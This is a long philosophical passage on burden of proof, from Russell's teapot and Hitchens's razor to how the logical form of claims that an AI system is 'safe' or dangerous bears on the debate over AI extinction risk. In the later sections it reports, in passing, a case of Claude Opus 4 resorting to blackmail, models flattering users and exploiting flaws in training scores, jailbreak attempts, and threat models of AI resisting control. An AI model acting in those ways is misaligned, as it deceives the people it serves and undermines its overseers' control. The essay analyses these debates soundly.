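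An atheist can answer that a claim doesn't become more probable because it concerns something nobody could detect. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined a man who says he has a dragon in his garage. When visitors propose tests, the man replies that the dragon is invisible, that it floats and that its fire gives off no heat. Sagan asked how this dragon differs from no dragon. Each reply protects the man's claim from a test but gives nobody a reason to believe it. Still, Reitan's objection doesn't require God's existence to be probable. If our knowledge of physical things isn't evidence about God, we can't use it to show that God is improbable, and the atheist needs another argument, such as the one from suffering.

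### When the comparison is fair

All of these objections concern Russell's 1958 argument. None overturns his 1952 argument that the inability to disprove a claim, whatever the claim is, is no reason to accept it or to criticize people who doubt it. Anyone who dismisses another claim as too unlikely to consider, whether it concerns a ghost, a side effect of a medicine or a danger from AI, has to show that it shares the features that make the teapot improbable.

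One such feature is that no known mechanism, other than a deliberate launch, could plausibly have put a teapot there. Collisions make craters in rocks, but no natural process in space makes china. There is also no record of similar objects, although astronomers have cataloged more than a million asteroids. Finally, the teapot is one of countless equally arbitrary possibilities. Sharlow asks why Russell didn't choose a trellis, a seesaw or a breadbox, since we have no good reason to prefer any of these to the others.

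If we expect few of many equally likely claims to be true, each must be improbable. Suppose 1,000 kinds of household object, including teapots, are equally likely to be orbiting between the Earth and Mars. If the teapot had a 50% chance of being there, so would each of the others, and we should expect to find about 500 kinds in orbit. If we expect no more than one kind, the teapot's chance can be at most one in 1,000. A longer list would lower that limit.

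Suppose someone warns that a new drug will cause liver failure in one patient in 50,000, and the manufacturer has tested it on 3,000 people without seeing a case. The trial is weak evidence against the warning, since it would have only about a 6% chance of including even one case if the warning were true. It is nearly as useless for finding this side effect as a telescope is for finding Russell's teapot. But unlike the teapot, the warning has reasons behind it. There is a known mechanism, because the liver breaks down many drugs and some of the products are poisonous. Similar cases have also occurred with other drugs. The manufacturer of troglitazone, a diabetes drug, withdrew it from the American market in 2000 after some patients suffered liver failure. Nor is liver failure an arbitrary choice, as hair turning into glass would be. The new drug's manufacturer therefore can't dismiss the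 warning by comparing it with the teapot, but the person who gives the warning still has to rely on reasons like these, and not just on the trial's failure to rule it out.

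## Hitchens's razor and the rule that existence claims carry the burden

Russell argued in 1952 that nobody has to believe a claim merely because nobody can disprove it. The journalist Christopher Hitchens made a related point more bluntly: "What can be asserted without evidence can also be dismissed without evidence." People call this Hitchens's razor, after Ockham's razor, the advice not to assume more things than an explanation needs. The sentence is on page 150 of Hitchens's book *God Is Not Great* (2007), as readers of the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog confirmed (Why Evolution Is True, *request for reader help*, 2013). Hitchens had used it four years earlier in a column for the online magazine *Slate* that attacked the Catholic Church's beatification of Mother Teresa (Hitchens 2003, quoted in Shermer 2010). The idea is much older, and appears in the Latin maxim *Quod gratis asseritur,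 gratis negatur*, "what is freely asserted is freely denied", where "freely" means without giving reasons.

In the book, the sentence comes in a passage about miracles. Hitchens added that it is even more true when the evidence believers eventually offer is shoddy and self-interested. That is a mistake, because shoddy evidence is still evidence. Someone has to examine it to find out that it is shoddy, and anyone who then rejects the miracle has a reason to. Strictly, the razor covers only claims with no evidence at all, which are rarer than its users tend to think.

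### Two ways to dismiss a claim

Dismissing a claim can mean declining to accept it or declaring it false. Suppose someone says, with no evidence, that the number of ravens alive today is even. A listener who declines to accept this doesn't believe it or rely on it. But declaring it false means claiming that the number is odd, with no more evidence than the speaker had.

Declining to accept a claim made without evidence is defensible, since people who had to accept every such claim would, as with the teapot, have to accept contradictory ones. But "without evidence" has to mean that neither the speaker nor the listener has any, and not just that the speaker didn't mention it. Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012), in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, distinguish a duty to have evidence from a duty to produce it. A foreign visitor may need a visa to be in the United States,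 but has to show it only in certain places, such as an airport. Similarly, a person who remarks that dinosaurs are extinct rarely gives evidence, and it would be odd to ask for some. A listener who dismissed the remark would be the one who had to explain.

Aijaz and colleagues also give an example of declining to accept a claim without declaring it false. A man arrives to clean his brother's gutters, finds that his own ladder is too short, and considers using his brother's. Unless he has good evidence that this ladder is safe, he shouldn't climb it. But he doesn't have to believe that it is unsafe, and can remain undecided.

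Declaring a claim false for lack of evidence breaks the razor's own rule. A listener who declares the raven claim false asserts, without evidence, that the number is odd. By the razor, anyone may dismiss that assertion too. If dismissing a claim means declaring it false, they may then assert that the number is even, which is the claim the listener rejected. On this reading, the razor allows people to assert both sides of any question on which nobody has evidence.

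Critics sometimes apply the razor to itself, since it is also an assertion and anyone could dismiss it if nothing supported it. People who read it as permission to withhold belief can answer that accepting every unsupported claim would mean accepting contradictory ones. That argument isn't available to those who read the razor as permission to declare unsupported claims false, and their reading would let a critic declare the razor itself false.

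The razor also causes trouble when both sides of a dispute use it. Suppose one person says a man wrote an unsigned letter, another says a woman did, and neither has any evidence. If each calls the other's claim false for lack of evidence, each ends up asserting their own claim only because the other hasn't proved theirs. If each only declines to accept the other's claim, neither has made a mistake yet, but each must also give up their own claim, because the razor applies to it too. The argument then ends, as it should, with neither person believing either claim.

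Antony makes this complaint about the New Atheists, a group of writers that included Hitchens and Dawkins. He takes the razor to express evidentialism, the view that a belief is rational only if the evidence supports it. The New Atheists applied this standard to belief in God, but it also applies to the belief, which most of them held, that there is no God or probably none. They sometimes offered evidence for that belief, such as the existence of evil, but Antony says those arguments played a minor part in their attacks.

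### The existence rule

People who quote the razor often rely on a wider rule, that anyone who claims something exists must support the claim, while anyone who denies it need not. Dare and Kingsbury (2008), in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, quote an early example from the philosopher George Berkeley's dialogue about whether matter exists. One character, Hylas, admits that he has no good reason to believe in matter, but resolves to go on believing in it until someone gives him a good reason not to. His opponent, Philonous, replies that the proof should lie "on him who has the affirmative". Most readers probably side with Hylas about matter, so the rule is less obvious than examples like goblins make it seem.

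One argument for the rule is that producing one white raven takes less work than searching the whole world for them, so it seems sensible to put the burden on the person who says they exist. In many disputes, though, the denier has the easier task. A homeowner who says that nobody is in the cellar can check, while someone who says that Aristotle sneezed on his twentieth birthday has no hope of producing a witness. The denier may also have better access to the evidence. Dare and Kingsbury point out that most countries make taxpayers prove how much taxable income they had. The reason given in New Zealand's official guidelines is that taxpayers know the facts and control the records. A taxpayer who says she had no other income is denying that something exists, but she still has to support her claim.

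The argument about effort also concerns only who should go and look. It doesn't tell anyone what to believe if nobody looks.

The other common argument is that life would be unmanageable if people had to take unsupported existence claims seriously. Anyone can invent a creature in a few seconds, and ruling it out might take years. In *The Presumption of Atheism* (1972), the philosopher Antony Flew made a similar point about Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is a prudent bet because believers may gain heaven and avoid hell. Flew wrote that infinitely many possible religions could make the same promises and threats, so a person who knows nothing about which is true would be betting arbitrarily.

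This is a good reason to decline most unsupported existence claims without investigating them, but not to accept unsupported denials. People can invent denials just as quickly, for instance that nobody has ever crossed a certain desert on foot or that no mushroom in a certain wood is poisonous, and someone who believed the claim about mushrooms could die. Claims that an invented creature exists are usually false because each creature, like Russell's teapot, is one of countless arbitrary possibilities. Other existence claims, such as "Some mushroom in this wood is poisonous", aren't far-fetched.

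### Flew's presumption of atheism

Flew worked out a careful version of the rule for the debate about God. He argued that the debate should start from a presumption of atheism, much as an English criminal trial starts from a presumption of innocence. He used "atheist" here in an unusual sense, to mean anyone who is not a theist. He called this negative atheism and distinguished it from positive atheism, the assertion that there is no God.

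Flew meant negative atheism to be even less committal than agnosticism. An agnostic, as Flew used the word, has already granted that the idea of God makes sense, and says she doesn't know whether God exists. A negative atheist hasn't yet granted that the idea makes sense. The theist therefore has to explain coherently what "God" means before giving any reasons to think that God exists. Flew thought we could more or less take that explanation for granted with the Loch Ness Monster.

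Flew accepted any sufficient reason as proof, not only a deduction, as a court does when it asks the prosecution to prove guilt. He also distinguished a presumption from a belief about what is likely. Lord Attlee, a former leader of the British Labour Party, had criticized a "general assumption" that welfare applicants are frauds unless they prove otherwise. Flew replied that an office can ask applicants to prove that they qualify without assuming that most of them are cheats. A presumption can also be the right place to start even if it is later overturned, as it was when a court convicted the murderer George Joseph Smith after presuming him innocent. Flew thought that believers could likewise accept his presumption and try to defeat it. He read Thomas Aquinas's five proofs of God's existence as an attempt to do so, since Aquinas offered them partly in answer to the objection that natural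 causes and human will explain everything we observe.

To justify starting from atheism, Flew first considers an old legal maxim that puts the burden of proof on the person who affirms, not the person who denies. He notes that a debater can affirm either side, since a debating society could vote on "this house affirms the existence of God" or on "this house takes its stand for positive atheism". He therefore translates the maxim more freely, so that the burden falls on the side that proposes the motion, because the opposition can't attack a case that nobody has made. He admits that this doesn't settle which side should do the proposing. In a criminal trial, the presumption of innocence settles it, and people adopt that presumption because they would rather acquit the guilty than convict the innocent. Someone with the opposite preference would be rational to presume guilt.

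Flew argues that the purpose of an inquiry about God is knowledge, and that nobody can know a thing without good grounds. He concludes that until someone produces good grounds for thinking that God exists, the only reasonable positions are negative atheism and agnosticism.

This argument is sound, but it also applies to positive atheists, who need good grounds to know that there is no God. Flew has shown that inquirers should start out believing neither side, which is the modest reading of Hitchens's razor. The name "presumption of atheism" makes this sound like a point in favor of atheism. Berhow's *Did the New Atheists Rationally Lack Belief?* recounts Plantinga's reply to atheists who say they have nothing to prove because they merely lack a belief. A theist could call himself an "aatheist", someone who merely lacks a belief in atheism, and demand that atheists do the proving. This reply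 is a fair answer to people who try to escape the burden of proof by defining a word, but it doesn't help the theist, because someone who merely lacks a belief in atheism doesn't yet believe in God.

### The Hanson–Scriven thesis

Other philosophers defended the stronger conclusion that Flew avoided. Michael Scriven wrote in 1966, in a sentence quoted by Dare and Kingsbury, that "atheism is obligatory in the absence of any evidence for God's existence". In his 1967 essay "What I Don't Believe", Norwood Russell Hanson proposed the general principle that when people have no good reason to think an existence claim is true, "that in itself is good reason for thinking the claim to be false". Antony, following the philosopher Thomas Morris, calls this the Hanson–Scriven thesis. Hanson's principle gives a person without evidence a reason to believe that the thing does not exist, while Flew's argument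 allows her to stay undecided.

Hanson's most persuasive support for the thesis was a series of examples, including the Abominable Snowman, the Loch Ness Monster and goblins. We have no good evidence for any of these, and we believe that none exists. Antony objects that Hanson gave no argument that lack of evidence is why we disbelieve in them. We may have other reasons, for instance that goblins would conflict with much of what we know about animals. Hanson also chose only ridiculous examples, when he could have asked about something like Sharlow's unknown bird in the Amazon jungle.

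*What's Wrong With God?* (1998) finds two views in Hanson's paper. The milder view is that we may conclude that a thing doesn't exist once we have examined all the reasons people have given for believing in it and found them inadequate. This is how scientists rejected phlogiston, a substance they had once thought burning things gave off. The more extreme view is that some claims don't deserve an examination. For example, parents wait for their children to outgrow believing in Santa Claus without trying to refute it. Hanson's comparisons between God and such things as the Loch Ness Monster suggest the extreme view, but his principle supports only the milder one, because nobody can say that there is no good reason for a claim without having looked at the reasons.

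The milder view is often correct, for the same reason that an empty net can be good evidence that a lake holds no pike. But if nobody has looked for reasons to believe in a thing, the lack of them isn't evidence either way. The thesis doesn't mention this search, though its force depends entirely on it. Graham Oppy, in *Weak Agnosticism Defended*, describes a strong agnostic who thinks there is no good evidence for God and still rejects any principle like Hanson's. She thinks reason requires her only to withhold assent from both sides.

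### Antony's objections

Antony argues against both the existence rule and the Hanson–Scriven thesis. He thinks the worst mistake about the burden of proof is treating it as a matter of logic rather than procedure. In a courtroom, a judge or an established rule determines who has the burden and what would meet it, and the rules differ between legal systems. In an ordinary argument nobody has that authority, so it may be unclear who has the burden, or whether anyone does.

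The burden of proof doesn't determine what people may believe, even when it is clear who bears it. Suppose a man says that there are no electrons, everyone agrees that the burden is on him, and he fails to meet it. The rest of us still can't rationally believe in electrons without evidence. In Aijaz and colleagues' terms, evidence is like a visa that everyone needs to have, even if only he has to show it. Antony concludes that atheists would need evidence for believing that there is no God even if the burden of proof never fell on them.

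His next objection is that people can reword positive claims as negative ones, and negative claims as positive ones. "Everything happens for a reason" becomes "there are no coincidences", and "there is nothing supernatural" becomes "reality is wholly natural". A rule that puts the burden on whoever makes the positive claim would move the burden whenever somebody reworded the claim. It would also get some cases backwards, because a person who says "there are no atoms" has to give evidence, while a person who says there are atoms usually doesn't. Dare and Kingsbury explain such cases well. Both people need evidence, but scientists have already gathered plenty for atoms, so the person who believes in them can point to it.

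Against the Hanson–Scriven thesis, Antony argues that anyone who follows it will end up believing a contradiction. He takes "good reason" in the thesis to mean strong evidence, enough to convince someone who began by disbelieving, because there is at least weak evidence for God, such as religious experience. His example concerns earthworms, and runs as follows:

1. There is no strong evidence that earthworms have even a primitive form of consciousness.
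2. So, by the thesis, we should believe that they are not conscious.
3. But we can restate "earthworms are not conscious" as an existence claim, that there is a boundary between conscious and non-conscious creatures somewhere above the level of earthworms.
4. There is no strong evidence for a boundary there either.
5. So, by the thesis, we should believe that there is no boundary above earthworms, which means that earthworms are conscious.

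Steps 2 and 5 reach contradictory conclusions, but step 5 assumes that there is a boundary somewhere. If consciousness fades out gradually, or if animals don't form a single ladder from lower to higher, someone can deny that there is a boundary above earthworms without saying that earthworms are conscious. A defender of the thesis can also object that people only talk about earthworms this way to make trouble for Hanson.

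### Barring artificial rewordings

A defender could perhaps rescue the existence rule by refusing to count artificial rewordings. The most promising way is to classify claims by logical form instead of grammar. "There is nothing supernatural" and "reality is wholly natural" look different, but both are universal statements that everything is natural. Their denial, "something is supernatural", is existential. The existence rule therefore puts the burden on whoever believes in the supernatural, however either view is worded. So far, this answers Antony, whose objection works against a rule about positive sentences but not yet against a rule about existential statements.

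The answer fails for "everything happens for a reason", because that statement is universal and existential at once. It says of every event that a reason for it exists. If we write R(y, x) for "y is a reason for x", the claim and its denial are:

∀x ∃y R(y, x), "for every event x, there is a reason y"

∃x ∀y ¬R(y, x), "there is an event x for which nothing is a reason"

Someone who claims that every event has a reason is saying that a great many reasons exist, and someone who denies it is saying that at least one event without a reason exists. Each also denies that something else exists. Both positions contain existence claims without any artificial rewording, so we can't use the rule to decide who has the burden.

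Disputes about causes raise the same problem. In the early 1980s doctors accepted that excess stomach acid causes peptic ulcers. In 1983 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began to report a link between ulcers and a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*. A society of Australian gastroenterologists rejected Marshall's report for its annual meeting, one of only eight it rejected out of 67. Marshall and Warren's 1988 trial clearly demonstrated the bacterium's role, but the US National Institutes of Health did not endorse antibiotics as the standard treatment until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury think doctors made a mistake about the burden of proof by treating the acid theory as true until overwhelming evidence overturned it. The existence rule would not have corrected them, since both theories claimed that something was present, either excess acid or a bacterium. Dare and Kingsbury also quote a critic who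 defends the doctors' caution because the existing drugs healed about 95% of cases within several weeks and had few side effects. That is a reason to change treatment slowly, but it isn't evidence about what causes ulcers.

The Hanson–Scriven thesis still fails even if we bar rewordings. Suppose someone has hidden a pearl under one of two cups, and we have no idea which. "There is a pearl under the left cup" and "there is a pearl under the right cup" are both plain existence claims about a physical object, and we have no good reason to believe either. The thesis implies that we have good reason to think each is false, yet we know one is true.

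Philosophers have hoped to find rules for assigning the burden of proof as clear as those in law, but the search has not gone well. In *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) concludes that none of the likely candidates helps on close inspection, whether it assigns the burden by the form of the claim, by how strongly people believe it or by the consequences. The existence rule is of the first kind. Consequences may be a better guide outside philosophy, where people have to act. The man with the ladder, for example, has good reason to demand more evidence that it is safe than that it is unsafe, because a fall would be much worse than leaving the gutter blocked.

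### The version that survives

Antony suggests that the best available rule for ordinary arguments may be a weaker one, citing James Cargile's *On the Burden of Proof* (1997). Anyone who expects others in a discussion to take a claim seriously must support it if asked. The rule applies to denials as well as assertions, so neither side wins by default. It is also manageable, because others can ignore a person who keeps inventing creatures unless he is ready to give reasons for his claims.

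Dare and Kingsbury reach much the same conclusion about any inquiry that aims only at the truth, in which they think everyone has the same burden. They allow exceptions when an unequal burden would bring out more of the truth. For instance, the buyer of a used car usually has to find out what is wrong with it. The seller knows the car better but has a motive to keep quiet, so the burden falls on the buyer, who wants to know.

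Hitchens's razor is still defensible as permission not to believe. If neither the speaker nor the listener has good reason to believe a claim, the listener may decline to accept it without refuting it first. A listener who calls the claim false has made a new claim and must give reasons for it, such as known facts that make the thing improbable, or a failed search that would probably have found the thing if it existed. The existence rule is still useful as practical advice to ask the person who says that a thing exists to go first, if that person could easily produce it. But a guide who tells walkers that no mushroom in the wood is poisonous must also give them reasons, even though he hasn't claimed that anything exists.

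## What kind of statement "this system is safe" is

A company that calls its AI system safe may be making any of at least four claims. These differ in logical form, so evidence that refutes one may not refute another, and the saying that you can't prove a negative fits some of them better than others. Critics' claims about danger vary just as much.

### Four meanings of "safe"

Standage had the strongest meaning in mind when he wrote that nobody can show a technology to be definitely safe. In this sense, no input ever leads to harm:

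∀x ¬H(x), "for every input x, x does not lead to harm"

Here x can be any input that anyone might ever give the system, in any setting. Hardly any useful system could satisfy this claim, and neither could a railway timetable or a kitchen knife. For example, if a chatbot correctly tells a man which bus goes to the hospital and the bus crashes, its answer has led to harm.

A company can make a narrower claim, that no input from a stated set violates a stated specification. A specification is an exact statement of what a system must never do, or must always do. The charity whose AI agent helps manage donor records might choose as its set every question of up to 1,000 characters that staff can type. It might then specify that the agent must never email a donor's home address to anyone outside the charity. If S(x) means that x belongs to the set, and V(x) that the agent's response to x could violate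 the specification, the claim is:

∀x (S(x) → ¬V(x)), "for every x, if x is in the set, then x cannot cause a violation"

This is also a universal statement, but its domain is finite and its terms are exact. Using 100 characters, staff could type about 10²⁰⁰⁰ different questions. Nobody could try them all, so the charity would need a general argument about how the agent works to prove it. Even then, the charity would have proved only what the specification covers, and an agent that never emails an address might still delete the whole database.

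The company might instead claim that the probability of harm in a stated use is below a stated figure, such as one in a million per request:

P(H | U) < 0.000001, "given a request from the stated use U, the probability of harm is less than one in a million"

This claim is about probability, so it is neither universal nor existential. If one request in ten million makes the agent leak an address, then some input does harm, but the claim is still true. A single leak would not refute it, though a leak among the first hundred requests would be strong evidence against it. The probability of harm also depends heavily on the stated use. Staff asking ordinary questions may almost never type the harmful request, but an outsider who has discovered it can send it a thousand times in an afternoon.

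The probability also depends on what precautions people take. *Munk AI debate*, a blog post about a 2023 public debate on whether AI threatens human survival, illustrates this with fires. An outside observer can say that fires spreading through cities are not a huge problem in practice, while the fire chief has to treat them as an extremely serious one. Both are right, because the observer takes the fire department for granted and the chief can't. Similarly, two people may agree about how an AI system behaves but disagree about whether it is dangerous, if one of them is counting on safeguards that nobody has built yet.

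The weakest of the four claims is often the comparative one, that the system is no more harmful than what it replaces:

E(harm from the new system) ≤ E(harm from what it replaces)

E stands for the expected harm, roughly the average over many years of use. If staff who handled the records by hand sent five addresses a year to the wrong people, and the agent sends two, the charity can truthfully make this claim even though the agent does harm every year. A company can also truthfully call a new model its safest yet even if all its models are dangerous.

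### Freedom from unacceptable risk

The engineering definition of safety is closest to the claim about probability. *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC Guide 51, 2014), which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish for people who write product standards, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". The guide's first edition had "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", and the *safety* entry in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, still uses "unacceptable". The difference in wording doesn't change the meaning, since the guide treats tolerable and acceptable risk as the same thing.

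Risk, in the guide, combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a bruise is a smaller risk than the same chance of a death. A risk is tolerable if it is at a level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. Designers should identify the likely users, the intended use and each hazard, meaning each potential source of harm. They should then reduce every risk that is not tolerable until it is. The result is a claim about every hazard:

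∀h T(h), "for every hazard h, the risk from h is tolerable"

This is again a universal statement, but about sources of harm, such as a toaster's live wires, rather than single uses of the toaster. One person's electric shock doesn't refute it if shocks are rare and mild enough. Designers may also judge a risk by comparing the product with similar ones, which brings in the comparative claim. The guide excludes the strongest meaning, because it treats some risk as inherent in every product. It calls the popular idea that "safe" means protected from all hazards a misunderstanding, and advises writers to avoid the word where they can, for instance by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

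Someone who objects that developers can't prove a negative may therefore be objecting to a claim that engineers don't make. But the engineers' definition depends on values as well as facts, so two people who agree that an agent leaks two addresses a year may disagree about whether it is safe. IEC's definition for systems that store electrical energy adds that intolerable risk "should be defined case by case". A developer can't simply apply the level of risk that people accept for batteries to a chatbot.

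The guide explains that "safe" means protected from recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm, which doesn't quite match its definition, because the definition also covers hazards that nobody has noticed. When the sedative thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957, doctors did not know that it causes birth defects. The drug was unsafe from the start under the definition, because the risk was intolerable whether or not anyone had recognized it, but under the explanation it became unsafe only when doctors discovered the hazard. The definition is closer to what people want from a safe product, but designers can only work on the hazards they know about. Unrecognized hazards matter for AI because people keep discovering new ways that AI systems fail.

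Guide 51 requires designers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covers uses that the supplier didn't intend but that result from readily predictable human behavior. People predictably try to trick chatbots into breaking their rules, so a company that followed the guide could hardly dismiss a harmful output by saying that its safety claim didn't cover tricks.

### What would count as unsafe

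*Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, a 2023 blog post, argues that "safe" has no content until someone says what would count as unsafe. Its example is a metal rod, which a manufacturer can rate for a certain load, temperature range and length of time. Engineers can then test the rod, and it fails if it bends too far. According to the post, nobody had anything like a specification of what language models must not do or where people should not use them. Testers could look for known kinds of failure, but they had no standard that a model could fail to meet.

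The post concludes that a model released without a clear statement of its safe uses is an unsafe model. By the post's own reasoning, this goes too far, because nobody can call the model unsafe either if nobody has said what "unsafe" means. One reader objected that a rod that meets a standard would make a car just as safe if the standard didn't exist. Another pointed out that people can talk sensibly about when a grizzly bear is safe, even though there is no explicit standard for it. The author agreed that things can be safe or unsafe without our knowing it, and suggested changing the title to be about what people can claim rather than what systems are.

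With that change the argument is right, and its requirement is easy to meet. A reader remarked that if a system killed 99% of life on Earth over ten years, almost everyone would call it unsafe without any further specification. The author accepted this as an informal but concrete idea of failure. The author was really criticizing people who call a model safe because nobody has convinced them that it will hurt anyone. They haven't yet made any of the four claims. Critics who call a model dangerous likewise have to say what they expect it to do.

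### Claims about danger

"Some input makes this system do harm" is the easiest of the critics' claims to prove, since one such input is enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a much stronger claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, "using anything remotely like current techniques" and today's understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. *counting arguments and ai* quotes this central sentence in full. The claim is universal, so one such superintelligence that left people alive would refute it, but testing this would require building one, which would kill everyone if the claim is true.

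"No method will make such systems safe" also looks like a plain universal statement, which one successful method would refute. But to recognize a successful method, people have to establish that the systems it produces are safe. If "safe" has its strongest meaning, the claim contains an existential statement as well:

∀m ∃x H(m, x), "for every method m, there is an input x that makes a system built by m do harm"

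To refute this, a developer would have to present a method and prove that no input makes the resulting system do harm. If "safe" means only that the risk is tolerable, the developer's task is easier, and the critic needs much better evidence than one bad output per method.

Developers make a mixed claim of their own if they say that some safeguard stops every attack, where an attack is an attempt to make the system do harm. If B(s, a) means "safeguard s stops attack a", the claim and its denial are:

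∃s ∀a B(s, a), "there is a safeguard s that stops every attack a"

∀s ∃a ¬B(s, a), "for every safeguard s, there is an attack a that s does not stop"

No observation can verify or refute the developers' claim that some safeguard withstands every possible attack. Verifying it would require testing one safeguard against every attack, and refuting it would require finding a successful attack on every possible safeguard, including those that nobody has invented yet.

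The order of "some" and "every" matters too. "For every attack, some safeguard stops it" is a much weaker claim than "some safeguard stops every attack", just as every lock may have a key although no key opens every lock. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), of the AI company Mechanize, write in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that OpenAI made its models far more controllable by releasing them, observing problems and patching them over successive versions. This process supports only the weaker claim, because a patch for each attack found so far doesn't provide one safeguard that will stop the next attack.

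A developer can make the strong claim testable by naming the safeguard. "This filter stops every attack" is a universal statement, and one attack that gets through refutes it. The record of safeguards in other industries gives little reason to expect such a claim to survive. ISO/IEC tells designers to remove hazards from the design before relying on guards, because experience has shown that even well-designed guards can fail or be violated.

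### The existence rule applied to AI

The existence rule puts the burden of proof on whoever says that something exists. If the dispute is about whether some input makes a system do harm or violate a specification, that burden falls on critics. It falls on developers if the dispute is about whether some safeguard stops every attack, or if critics deny that any method will make such systems safe.

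A developer could even use the rule to shift the burden of proof to critics without producing any evidence. Suppose the developer says that some filter stops every attack and, when critics ask for proof, names the filter. The claim is now universal, so critics who doubt it are asserting that some attack gets through, and by the rule they must find one. Naming the filter gives critics something to test, but it is no reason to believe that the filter works.

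The rule doesn't cover the claims about probability and comparison. Neither "the risk is below one in a million" nor its negation, "the risk is one in a million or more", is a claim that something exists. These claims are the closest to the engineers' definition, so they are the ones people are most likely to need the rule for.

Formal debates don't solve the problem either. In a 2023 debate, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued for the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. A reader commenting on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* accused Tegmark of reversing the burden of proof. If Tegmark asked his opponents to prove that AI poses no threat, the reader had a point about procedure, because Tegmark's side was proposing the motion. But the organizers could have chosen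 the opposite motion, which would have put the burden on the other side without changing the evidence.

### The charge of unfalsifiability

People who reject warnings about AI often complain that nothing could show the warnings to be false. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), an essay for his venture capital firm, a16z, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that people who fear AI will kill everyone hold a non-scientific position. He asked, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He wrote that these questions go mainly unanswered, apart from "You can't prove it won't happen!"

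Andreessen is right that this answer is no reason to believe in the catastrophe, for the reason Russell gave in 1952. But the warning's logical form explains part of Andreessen's complaint. "Some AI system will one day kill everyone" is an existential statement with no time limit, so no observation can refute it. It could still be true. Popper's "There are white ravens" has the same form and is true, since birdwatchers have photographed some on Vancouver Island.

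Andreessen also makes a claim of his own, that "AI will not destroy the world". This is a universal statement about every AI system at all future times, so no observation so far could verify it. He argues that AI is not alive and so has no goals and doesn't want to kill anyone. This is a weak reason, since an autopilot doesn't want anything and can still fly a plane into a mountain. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a more careful denial in an interview with TIME (*Yann LeCun*): "There's certainly no existential risk with current AI systems." That covers a limited number of systems whose abilities people could examine, so he could support it without predicting what later systems will do.

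Barnett and colleagues argue in more detail that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is unfalsifiable. They object that it makes no testable predictions about earlier and weaker systems, and they describe its method as closer to theology than to science. They agree that demanding to see an unfriendly superintelligence would be unreasonable. Yudkowsky and Soares do list evidence from existing models, including a case in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail. They say this evidence fits their theory that training gives AI systems alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that the listed behaviors are rare and distinctly human.

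Their charge that the theory is unfalsifiable is in some tension with another argument in the same essay. They point out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone, though they think the theory would most naturally predict such plotting. If that observation counts against the theory, the theory is falsifiable. Their better complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares keep declaring their views compatible with new evidence that seems to challenge those views.

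Yudkowsky and Soares give friendly behavior little weight because companies train a model over and over until it produces friendly answers, so they would expect them whatever drives the model has. If a friendly model and a dangerous one were equally likely to behave well, good behavior would be no more informative than a telescope's failure to show Russell's teapot. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say this about anybody. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office may be generous or may be planning to poison everyone, but the second explanation is implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

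The cookies are a poor comparison, because people have eaten countless batches of office cookies and hardly anyone has died. That record, and not just the lack of evidence for a plot, makes a plot implausible. Superintelligent AI has no such record. Barnett and colleagues offer the nearest equivalent, which is that models became safer from GPT-1 to GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this record comes from systems too weak to kill everyone, and that methods tested on weak systems will have to work the first time on a system strong enough to do so. Barnett and colleagues expect that people could learn from many intermediate systems, which would be strong enough to resist control in some circumstances but not in others. This is the most important disagreement between the two groups, and observing intermediate systems could help settle it.

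A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues objected to their insistence that only empirical evidence counts. The objection is partly unfair, since they also examine the theoretical case. They argue, for example, that evolution is a bad model for AI training because evolution shapes a brain only indirectly, through genes, whereas training adjusts every part of a neural network directly. But they do say that the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents in existing systems. Anyone who had followed that rule strictly in the 1930s would have thought nuclear weapons unlikely.

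### Testing the comparison with the teapot

*Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), a post on a personal blog, makes the teapot argument without mentioning the teapot. It calls the evidence for existential risk negligible, and warns that anyone who accepted claims on such evidence would also have to believe many other crazy-sounding things. It says that climate change and nuclear war, unlike AI, have a proven threat model and clear evidence. But nobody has observed a large nuclear war, so the fear that one could end civilization also depends on theory, though that theory draws on much better data than we have about superintelligence.

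*Munk AI debate* argues that a danger can deserve to be taken seriously before anyone has a precise model of it, tested against data. Suppose astronomers see a fleet of alien spaceships approaching Earth, closer each year. Nobody could offer a validated model of the chance that the aliens will wipe us out, but it would clearly be wrong to call that chance negligible. The example works against the demand for a model, but it doesn't show that AI resembles the fleet, and a skeptic can answer that the astronomers have at least seen the ships.

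The teapot is improbable because it has no plausible mechanism, there is no record of similar cases, and it is one of countless arbitrary possibilities. The danger from AI is like the teapot only if it shares these features. The modest claim that some input makes a system do harm has none of them, so the comparison fails. Similar cases are on record, and even Barnett and colleagues accept that existing models flatter their users and exploit flaws in the way training scores their work.

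Human extinction is a harder case. Critics argue that training may produce goals nobody intended in a system too capable for people to stop. Others dispute this mechanism, but it doesn't depend on an invented event, as the teapot depends on a secret launch. There is little precedent, since no AI system has wiped out a species, although humans, the most capable species so far, have wiped out many. The possibility isn't arbitrary either, because companies are deliberately building more capable systems, which is where critics expect the danger to come from. Ng's example of aliens who follow our radio waves to Earth is closer to the teapot, since nobody has found any sign of aliens.

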